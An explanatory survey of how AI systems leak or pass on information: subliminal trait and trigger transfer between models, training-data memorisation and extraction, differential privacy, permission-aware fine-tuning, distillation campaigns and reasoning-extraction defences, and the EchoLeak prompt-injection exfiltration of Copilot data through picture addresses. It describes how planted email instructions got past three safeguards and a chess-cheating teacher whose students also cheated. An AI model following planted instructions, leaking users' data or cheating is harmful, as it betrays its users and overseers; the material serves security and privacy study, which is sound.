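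Repeating lists did not make up for having fewer of them. Higher-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 lists still fell short of those trained twice on 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few examples, but that memorising gets more complicated with each new one, until adopting the teacher's bias is the simpler way to fit them all.

LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to produce but is not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) provides some support for this from another model. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher biased toward cats generated cats more often than the original model did.

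Feng and colleagues also found that the transfer was stronger when training included a penalty that keeps the student's weights close to where they started, which developers can add to try to limit side effects. They advise people who audit machine-written data to consider how a developer will train on it, because the same lists can pass on a trait strongly under one training set-up and barely at all under another.

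### Skills, triggers and facts

A love of cats is easy to produce with a one-line instruction, so it doesn't show whether more complicated things can be passed on. Dubiński and colleagues, including three of the original researchers, tested harder cases.

Researchers fine-tuned a teacher model to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when the researchers applied LoRA to only one part of both models. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 27%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

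Another teacher answered in French whenever a question included a woman's name. Its students were trained only on numbers, yet they answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question included one of the names used to train the teacher. They never did so when the question included a man's name or no name. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could easily miss this behavior. A third teacher cheated at chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

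At each point in the teacher's text, most of these students learned the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which a reader of the text would not see. The French habit also passed through plain number lists, but more weakly and only with 50 times as many lists. Counting passed through ordinary text.

These findings are a problem for rules meant to keep a model from learning certain traits. A company might forbid training on anything written by a model that cheats, then allow that model's number lists because they look harmless. A filter that checks only the contents of the lists cannot enforce such a rule.

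This effect seems less likely to undermine restrictions on facts. The nearest test used an arbitrary function, computed by a small random network, that no model could have seen before. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student that learned from the teacher's plain text found out only that an answer consists of four whole numbers. No teacher in these experiments passed on a particular fact, such as a patient's diagnosis.

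Because the effect depends on a shared starting point, developers can record which model wrote each piece of training text and avoid training that model's relatives on it. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal, so re-encoding can help the defender here, although it often defeats filters. The paraphrasing model must not have the trait, because Blank and colleagues found that paraphrases can carry the signal too.

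These precautions don't cover phantom transfer, a related effect that Feng and colleagues describe. In phantom transfer, a preference passes through a teacher's ordinary written answers and can cross between unrelated models. Follow-up studies traced this to faint clues in the wording. People and models can often spot these clues, so better filters may help.

In another related effect, researchers use the teacher only to select examples from an existing collection of paired answers, in which people have marked the better answer in each pair. The student still acquires a bias from the selection. Every example is genuine and would pass inspection on its own, because the signal lies in which examples the researchers kept.

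## Can a model trained on restricted data keep it from people without permission?

An organisation can't leave restricted data out of training if it wants its model to learn from that data. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters the way its doctors do, for example, has to train it on the doctors' letters. Each letter has a list of people who may open it, but training doesn't carry those lists over into the model.

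The lists disappear because each training step adjusts the same weights to fit a batch of letters. After thousands of steps, each weight reflects small adjustments from letters with different permissions. An ordinary model uses the same weights to answer everyone.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, gives the example of Bob, who works outside human resources. Bob isn't allowed to open the company's pay policies, but he is allowed to use an assistant that the company has fine-tuned on them. He could learn their contents by asking the assistant, or by accident while using it to draft an email. A filter on the assistant's answers can look for text that resembles a salary or a medical record, but it can't detect whether a sentence came from a document that Bob isn't allowed to open.

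Telling the model who may know what is also not enough. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested this form of access control in *Permissioned LLMs* and found it ineffective.

### How much text models repeat

A good model can often finish a sentence it has never seen, so a correct continuation doesn't prove that it memorised the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 from entries written after that data ended. The model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages, but also of about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

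A rate of 0.74% would still mean 7,400 passages in every million. The rate also varies greatly between texts. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in a later book by the same author.

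Most of those passages would almost never appear in an answer. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was recoverable word for word within 100,000 attempts, and some memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe to recover. But someone who has the model's weights can read the probabilities directly, and could use them to test a guess about the contents of a confidential letter.

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on the first Harry Potter book. They recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They did not have to get around any safeguards for the Gemini and Grok results. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less, and newer models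 have since replaced all four. The results still show that a model's refusal to recite a text is no evidence that the text is missing from its weights.

An organisation may worry more about users who aren't trying to extract training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked the output of three open models against all their training data. In response to everyday sentences, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data, compared with 9.0–13.6% in tests designed to draw such text out. When the models generated text freely, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%. Most of this copied text was boilerplate such as software licences, which appear many times in the data, but some passages appeared only once.

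All these figures count only exact or nearly exact wording, but Bob could learn the pay policy just as well from a paraphrase. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites research that compared the meaning of outputs with the training data and found leaks that comparing the wording could miss.

### A limit on each record's influence

Differential privacy doesn't depend on wording, because it limits what anyone can infer from the model by any means. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *A* be the training procedure, let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private if

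P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual training method caps how much each record can affect a step, then adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any one record.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain letter was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 1, and seeing the model can multiply them by at most *e*^ε. The observer can therefore become at most

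*e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε)

sure. When ε = 1, this is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. When ε = 2, it is 7.39/8.39, or 88%. An observer who started at 1 in 1,000 could reach only about 1 in 136 when ε = 2.

This protection covers one record, but a diagnosis may appear in a letter, a laboratory report, a bill and the transcript of a phone call. Removing one of these records can change the probabilities by a factor of up to *e*^ε, so removing all four can change them by a factor of up to *e*^4ε. For a fact in *k* records, the guarantee therefore weakens from ε to *k*ε. The table shows how sure an observer who starts at 50% could become that the fact was in the data.

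| Records containing the fact | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

These are upper limits, and a real observer may learn much less. But once the same information exists in a few different forms, differential privacy no longer rules out an observer becoming nearly certain of it. The hospital could count everything about one patient as a single record, if it could find all of it. Otherwise it could train with a smaller ε, which means more noise. Bhatt and colleagues argue that company secrets are spread over so many related documents that the noise would make the model useless.

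*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's attempt to apply differential privacy throughout pre-training. The model has a billion weights, and at its release it was the largest open language model trained this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2, and its δ, which roughly allows for rare outcomes that exceed that limit, is about one in ten billion.

A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. In the worst case, the bottom row of the table applies, even without counting copies and paraphrases on other websites. In practice, VaultGemma may protect text better than this. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, though it detected some in every earlier Gemma model it trained without differential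 privacy.

The noise reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On easy school science questions, it scored 52%, compared with 71%. Google says it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe, but one would expect a large loss on trivia from a method that limits how much a model can learn from any one page. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns a related trade-off between privacy and a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact.

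### Leaks around the training step

Differential privacy guarantees usually cover only training. In 2023, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that the steps before and after training can leak information that the training protects. They called these leaks privacy side channels.

Another of their examples is deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly identical records. Developers do this partly for privacy, because models memorise repeated text more readily. But deduplication can make whether one record is kept depend on another. If a filter deletes a letter only when a similar one is present, the deletion reveals that the similar one existed. The researchers built picture collections that differed in one picture before deduplication and in 256 afterwards. The training step's privacy guarantee is for data sets that differ in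 one record, so it no longer applied to the original collections. For systems with a stated ε of 1, 1.5 and 3, the researchers measured true values of at least 7.5, 17 and 22.

At ε = 7.5, the limit on an observer's certainty rises from 73% to 99.9%. This was a deliberate worst case, in which somebody added pictures to the collection to spy on another picture in it. A hospital that writes all its own letters is less exposed to such tampering than a developer that collects text from the open web.

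Filters on a model's answers can leak too. Some products block any output that matches the training data, so a user who sees a block can infer that the text was in that data. In one test, researchers recovered about 90% of 1,000 secret keys that were in the filter's list but never in the model's training data. Differentially private training would not have prevented this, because the leak came entirely from the filter.

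Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that developers have to calculate the guarantee for the whole system, including each filter. Later work has done this only in part. Google states that VaultGemma's guarantee begins after it has sampled the documents and packed them into sequences. Its privacy calculation also accounts for the random method it uses to draw training batches. But the guarantee does not cover the filters Google applied beforehand, and Google calls the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, "non-private". The 2023 paper also identified tokenizers as a side channel, because their vocabulary can include rare words from the data used to build them.

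Even a guarantee for the whole system would not amount to access control. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that access control is absolute, so a limit on probabilities can't provide it. Differential privacy also hides an individual letter from everyone who uses the model, including the doctor who wrote it, but the hospital wants the doctor to get the details and the receptionist to get nothing.

### Separate weights for separate permissions

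Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document used to fine-tune it. The rule works even when the model paraphrases the documents or otherwise changes the form of the information, because its users could already have looked that information up. But the rule depends on the permissions being right. If someone has pasted a secret into a memo that everyone at the company can open, the model can repeat the secret to all of them.

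The difficulty is finding enough documents that enough people are allowed to read. Suppose a company has 100 memos. Ana may read all of them, Ben may read 60, and Carla may read 20 of Ben's 60. A model for all three can be trained on only 20 memos, while only Ana may use a model trained on all 100. One way to choose is to multiply the number of readers by the number of memos, which gives 60 for all three people, 120 for Ana and Ben, and 100 for Ana alone. By this measure, the best compromise is a model for Ana and Ben.

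No known method quickly finds the best combination in every large organisation. A shortcut is to try each group of readers that already appears on some document's access list. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents. Permissions can also change after training. If Ben loses access to all the memos, the company can take the model away from him. But if it restricts just one of the 60 memos to Ana, it has to retrain the model or take it away from Ben.

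Jayaraman and colleagues keep one shared model but give each set of permissions its own LoRA adapter, a small addition to the frozen weights. The system checks who is asking and switches on only the adapters trained on data that person may read. A reference monitor can then control access again, because each adapter can have its own access list, unlike a fact spread through shared weights.

The team tested this on two open models, with data divided into between three and ten sets of permissions. It worked well for people entitled to one set. For people entitled to several, the researchers compared three methods:

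- Switching on several adapters at once costs almost nothing, but the adapters interfere with one another, and quality collapses beyond two.
- Merging adapters in advance copes better with larger numbers, but quality still falls as the number grows.
- Training a new adapter for each combination gives the best answers but takes far more computing. Ten sets of permissions have 1,023 possible combinations, though a real organisation would use only some of them.

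For a person allowed to use two datasets, an adapter trained on both gave exact answers to short factual questions 59 percentage points more often than one trained on other data. The advantage was only 20 points when two adapters were used together and 18 points when adapters were merged.

When researchers divided medical questions by topic, using the wrong adapter made almost no difference to answer quality. The adapters were trained on different records, but the records were so similar that the adapters learned much the same things. Separate weights keep a restricted record from influencing an answer, but the model can still learn the same fact from a record that the user is allowed to read.

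*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rigidly dividing a model's weights is impractical because restricted knowledge is so hard to separate from general ability. It proposes steering the internal activity of one shared model according to the user's permissions. This avoids training many adapters but gives up the main advantage of separation. If the shared weights have learned from the restricted data, the steering must work every time to keep that data from users without permission.

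*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that larger modules can work. The system starts with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner trains a module, called an expert, alongside a frozen copy of the public model and hands over only the module. A component called the router then decides which experts process each token. The final model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them at a time, so it takes considerably more computation to run than the public model.

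Adding seven experts to the public model raised its average score across 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller test, the modular model scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data without restrictions scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

An expert can still reveal some of its owner's data while it is switched on. Shi and colleagues tried to recover 10,000 mathematical documents and extracted 0.1% from a model not trained on them, 1.6% from a model trained on them, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included. They advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy. An owner who publishes an expert also loses control over who switches it on, so the method can enforce permissions only while somebody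 trusted runs the model.

Removing an expert may also leave a trace of its owner's data, though probably a slight one. In an optional last step, each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer uses all the picks to tune the router. If an owner later withdraws, the developer removes its expert, but its picks have already influenced the rest of the router. The developer can avoid this by skipping the step, which would lower the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

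### Fetching documents when someone asks

The simplest way to keep permissions on documents is to leave them in files instead of training on them, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested for material filtered out of training. A retrieval-augmented generation system searches the files the user may open and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Permission changes take effect at the next question, without retraining.

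Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless see retrieval as an addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement. They say that fine-tuning gives a model a better grasp of an organisation's knowledge and saves money because the prompts can be shorter. The hospital could combine the two by fine-tuning the model on templates and guidelines that all its staff may read, then fetching a patient's letters only when that patient's doctor asks for a draft.

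Checking only the permissions of the person who asks is not enough if someone else will read the answer. Suppose Alice uses an assistant to reply to an email from Bob. The assistant may search everything Alice can open, but the reply goes to Bob. Bhatt and colleagues showed that an email with planted instructions could get confidential material into such a reply, hidden so that Alice would miss it when she checked the draft. They recommend fetching only documents that both Alice and Bob may read, much as flow labels would require of a running agent. This prevents the leak, but it also stops the assistant from using Alice's private notes, even for a reply that wouldn't reveal anything in them.

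## Can a model answer questions without teaching its rivals?

A company that sells a model's answers wants to prevent distillation, in which a customer uses those answers to train a competing model. Permissions can keep a patient's letter from the wrong reader, but they don't help here, because every paying customer is entitled to read the answers.

### How a student learns from answers

The copier sends the teacher model a large set of questions, stores the answers, and fine-tunes a student model on the pairs. The student works through each answer one token at a time, predicting what comes next. Let *x* be the question, let *y*₁ to *y*ₙ be the tokens of the teacher's answer, and let *q* be the probability that the student gives to each. Training reduces the total

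*L* = −Σ ln *q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁).

If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, that word adds 2.3 to the total. Once training raises the probability to 80%, the word adds only 0.22. After training on enough answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even in response to questions nobody asked the teacher.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that student models traditionally learned from the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs, and that a seller can withhold those probabilities. The formula above needs only the teacher's text. Some copiers also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts.

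Distillation is often legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They object to adversarial distillation, which often breaks the seller's terms of use, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

As with the analog hole, a useful answer has to reach the customer in readable form, and a rival can train a student model on anything the customer can read. Sellers can't protect their answers by rewording them, because the student learns from the content of the answers rather than through subliminal learning.

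But a film is complete before anyone buys it, so a single leaked copy is enough for the darknet argument to apply, whereas no single answer contains the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much a student model gains depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power the copier has for training. The seller also produces each answer on request, so it can see who is asking, refuse, or send a different answer, which a studio can't do with a disc it has already sold. Once a copier has gathered a million answers, the seller loses this advantage, because the collection can spread as easily as a film.

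### Who is copying whom?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
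|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use |

This averages about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. But some accounts far exceeded this average, since Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through only hundreds of accounts.

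Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

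Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. The only misuse it reports of the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, is one case of distillation. Anthropic has since cited the report for the claim that Zhipu, another Chinese company, distilled the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models.

The same month, a joint US advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

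The advisory offers little public support for that last claim, and some of its dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later. Sokhansanj had already pointed out in July that DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet its models are among China's most powerful. This doesn't clear DeepSeek, which may have taken more from other American companies, but it is a reason to doubt that the amount of copying explains a company's success.

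Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI withholds that text from its customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, reports that people manipulated its models into reproducing this reasoning in readable form. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. Those users averaged four prompts each over the two days, too few for a limit on each account to catch. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

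OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment and printed no reply.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* paper by DeepSeek researchers as a rebuttal of the earlier claim that the company built its R1 model by copying American ones. DeepSeek faced similar accusations again in 2026, and Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's warning to US lawmakers about the company's "ongoing efforts to free-ride".

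Critics see hypocrisy in AI companies' complaints about distillation. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini and remarks on the irony of these companies complaining about data theft. Among the accusers, OpenAI collected YouTube transcripts and Anthropic collected pirated books. Sokhansanj adds that Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill one another.

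Anthropic and OpenAI separately argue that a student can acquire a teacher's dangerous abilities without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse harmful requests. That would be a problem regardless of who deserves to own the data, even if the teacher's maker had behaved badly. Sokhansanj takes the concern seriously but says nobody knows how much distillation adds to such abilities, and proposes that a US government institute measure it.

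### Hiding the reasoning

A model's reasoning is usually more useful to a copier than its answer, because the reasoning shows how to reach the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore show customers a summary of the reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. These figures come from *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news account of the company's defences.

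The July campaign exposed a weakness in hiding text that a model still has to use. OpenAI stresses that the operators "did not break our encryption". They manipulated the model into repeating, in one conversation, reasoning that OpenAI had encrypted in another. This worked because the model could decode the text, just as a DVD player must be able to decrypt a film to play it.

OpenAI runs its model on its own machines, so it could fix the flaw for everyone at once. Its system now drops the protected reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and it checks what the model sends to outside tools. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt were independent, a copier would need about 500 tries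 per success instead of two. OpenAI ran this test itself and chose the attacks, so attacks it didn't test may succeed more often.

Hiding a model's reasoning harms customers who never meant to copy anything. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. It also harms researchers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google began to hide Gemini's reasoning for fear of distillation, although prominent early research had built on it.

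Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't protect its judgments either. DeepSeek's alleged requests included asking Claude to grade answers. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, about as much as the tax program's bill in the confinement problem, but a student model can learn from thousands of such grades without seeing Claude's reasoning.

### Finding the accounts

Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts, all testing the same ability, look suspicious even if each one, such as a request for help with data analysis, would look innocent alone. Anthropic looks for this repetition and for accounts that share payment methods or act at the same time. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately.

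Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bans whole networks, totaling thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week. Honest customers who bought access through such a network may lose it too.

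Javaheri and colleagues think judging requests in batches is more promising than judging each answer separately, because a researcher who wants the steps of a proof and a rival who wants to train a model on them may type the same question. But they infer from what companies have published that such systems mostly find a campaign after it has collected its data. Stopping a campaign in progress requires linking accounts in different places before they have done much.

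### Changing or refusing the answers

The US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, so that the copiers gain less from training on them. One published method, antidistillation sampling, changes the word choices of the model being copied (the teacher) in ways meant to weaken any model trained on its answers (the student), but this also weakens the teacher. At the mildest setting Javaheri and colleagues tried, the teacher lost 10% of its performance, which they think would already be too much for a commercial product.

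A seller can limit that damage by altering answers only for suspects, but then a wrongly suspected customer gets bad answers without knowing why. Anthropic announced a similar measure in June 2026 for people using its Fable 5 model to develop competing models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and its estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the same statement, its measures against distillation are visible, so an honest customer who is blocked can at least complain.

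Refusing a whole subject is blunter and probably more dependable, because a rival gets no answers to train on. Fable 5's safeguards block cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that this foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. They consider the trade-off sensible for that subject, but a company that refused every question worth copying would have nothing to sell.

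### Anthropic's 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reported early evidence of a cut of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more exact version, in which the reduction is in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers".

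One defence has three layers. The first restricts who can reuse a model's reasoning and where. For example, newer accounts can't edit a conversation's history, and older models can't read newer models' reasoning. The second is a pair of filters that detect and block attempts to extract reasoning, including attempts to get it in another language. The third discourages repeated attempts by tightening usage limits and charging for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

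The filters wrongly block fewer than one honest request in a thousand, but that could still mean hundreds per million, and customers pay for those blocked requests. Some developers have to rewrite their software because they can no longer edit the conversation history. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and warns that copiers may move to a company with weaker defences.

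If a copier could once gather the reasoning it wanted in a month, the same effort would now take 10 months after a 90% cut in extraction and more than eight years after a 99% cut. Either delay matters because a model can be out of date within a year. But Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so if a copier found an unnoticed route, the measured cut would be larger than the real one.

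### What further training recovers

Javaheri and colleagues had published a less encouraging result in September. Earlier tests of these defences measured the student model immediately after distillation. But a serious copier would probably then use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

The researchers first checked whether a copier would have reason to do this. They trained a range of small models on mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best for the models small enough to receive both.

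They then tested antidistillation sampling on a student with half a billion weights, and it reduced the student's scores after distillation, as its designers intended. After reinforcement learning, students of the mildly and moderately altered teachers had almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher, and all of them beat a student that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and it reduced the teacher's performance by 86%.

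In practice, companies defend their models by showing customers summaries and answers instead of the full reasoning. The researchers tested this defence with an open teacher, whose full reasoning anyone can see. They trained some students on that reasoning and others on an approximation rebuilt from summaries and answers. The students trained on the rebuilt reasoning scored lower after distillation, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and the companies approved the release.

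Even rough reasoning can be good enough. Suppose distillation raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1% per attempt. A test that allows one attempt would barely detect the change. But in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% to 63%, and reinforcement learning needs at least one success to learn from. In Javaheri and colleagues' models, distillation likewise increased the range of problems that a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the successes more reliable.

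Anthropic's claim and this finding can both be true, because Anthropic counts how much hidden reasoning copiers take, while Javaheri and colleagues measure what a student can learn without it. If a student learns nearly as much from rebuilt reasoning, a 99% cut in stolen reasoning may reduce its abilities very little. In its description of the post, Anthropic says it has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%, which is a broader claim than a count of reasoning tokens can support.

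O'Shei reports, however, that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, students given exact reasoning still did better than those given summaries after "lightweight" reinforcement learning. This conflicts less with the Oxford result than it appears to. OpenAI's comparison used the summaries themselves, whereas Javaheri and colleagues trained on reasoning rebuilt from summaries, and more reinforcement learning might close the gap OpenAI found. The Oxford students also had at most 3 billion weights and were trained only on mathematics, where short summaries may preserve most of what matters, but a summary probably loses more in a programming task with hundreds of steps.

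Hiding a model's reasoning seems to make copying more expensive without preventing it. The copier has to pay for reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues call the most compute-intensive stage of training after pre-training. A small firm may not be able to afford this. The companies that the US agencies accuse already train large models, so their supply of advanced chips is more likely to limit them than money is.

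### Are a model's answers trade secrets?

A company that can't stop rivals from copying its model may hope to sue them. US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A model's weights fit this description well, but a rival that distills the model never obtains them.

A model's ordinary answers are hard to protect by law. Sokhansanj points out that anyone with an account can get them, and that the company's business is to sell as many as it can. Copyright helps little, because a model can't be an author and its output is protected only where a person contributed enough. Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, which a distiller could claim to be doing, although the seller's terms may forbid it.

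The best precedent for the sellers is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, which concerned life insurance quotes that anyone could look up online for free. A federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against people accused of collecting enough quotes to acquire a competitively important part of the underlying database. By analogy, gathering 13 million of a model's answers through false accounts might be taking a trade secret, even if each answer is public. Sokhansanj thinks the analogy fails because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. This seems right, since a model has no stored table of answers for a distiller to copy, but no court appears to have decided the point for distillation.

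Sokhansanj made one exception in July 2026, when he wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get full, non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. The campaign against OpenAI was under way that month, though OpenAI didn't disclose it until September. OpenAI has a much stronger claim that its models' reasoning is a secret than that their answers are, because it encrypts the reasoning and withholds it from every customer. It would still have to prove who took the reasoning, and its public attribution to Moonshot contains nothing a court could test.

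The claim would be weaker against a copier who used the method Javaheri and colleagues tested, because that copier works from summaries and answers that the company chose to send.

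## How have AI products leaked data through pictures, links and network traffic?

AI products can also leak their users' private data. An assistant that can open someone's email and files is usually restricted in where it may send them. Researchers have repeatedly extracted such data anyway, mostly through functions the product needed for its ordinary work, such as displaying a picture or looking up a website's address. An eavesdropper can sometimes work out what a user is discussing with a chatbot from the size and timing of the chatbot's encrypted messages.

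### Pictures and links

When a chat window displays a picture from the web, it requests the picture from the server that stores it. The server receives the full address, which can include extra text after the name of the site. Shops use this to track who opens a newsletter, by giving the picture in each customer's copy a slightly different address. If an AI assistant's answer includes a picture whose address contains a line from a private file, the server receives that line as soon as the window requests the picture.

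In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, told Microsoft about such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the leak started with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company and didn't require the employee who received it to click on anything. The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot searched the inbox for relevant material. Copilot could then follow instructions planted in the email and put confidential details from the employee's messages or files into a picture's address.

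Microsoft had three defences. A classifier looked for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed pictures only from approved sites. Aim Labs got past all three. The browser rule failed because one approved site was a Microsoft service that could fetch material from elsewhere. The browser itself contacted only that service, so it never broke the rule. Lampson's transitivity rule would have forbidden this, because the service was neither confined nor safe to trust with an address that Copilot had written.

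Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside emails away from Copilot. That restores a boundary between Copilot and outside senders, but Copilot may then miss a customer's message that the employee wanted it to find.

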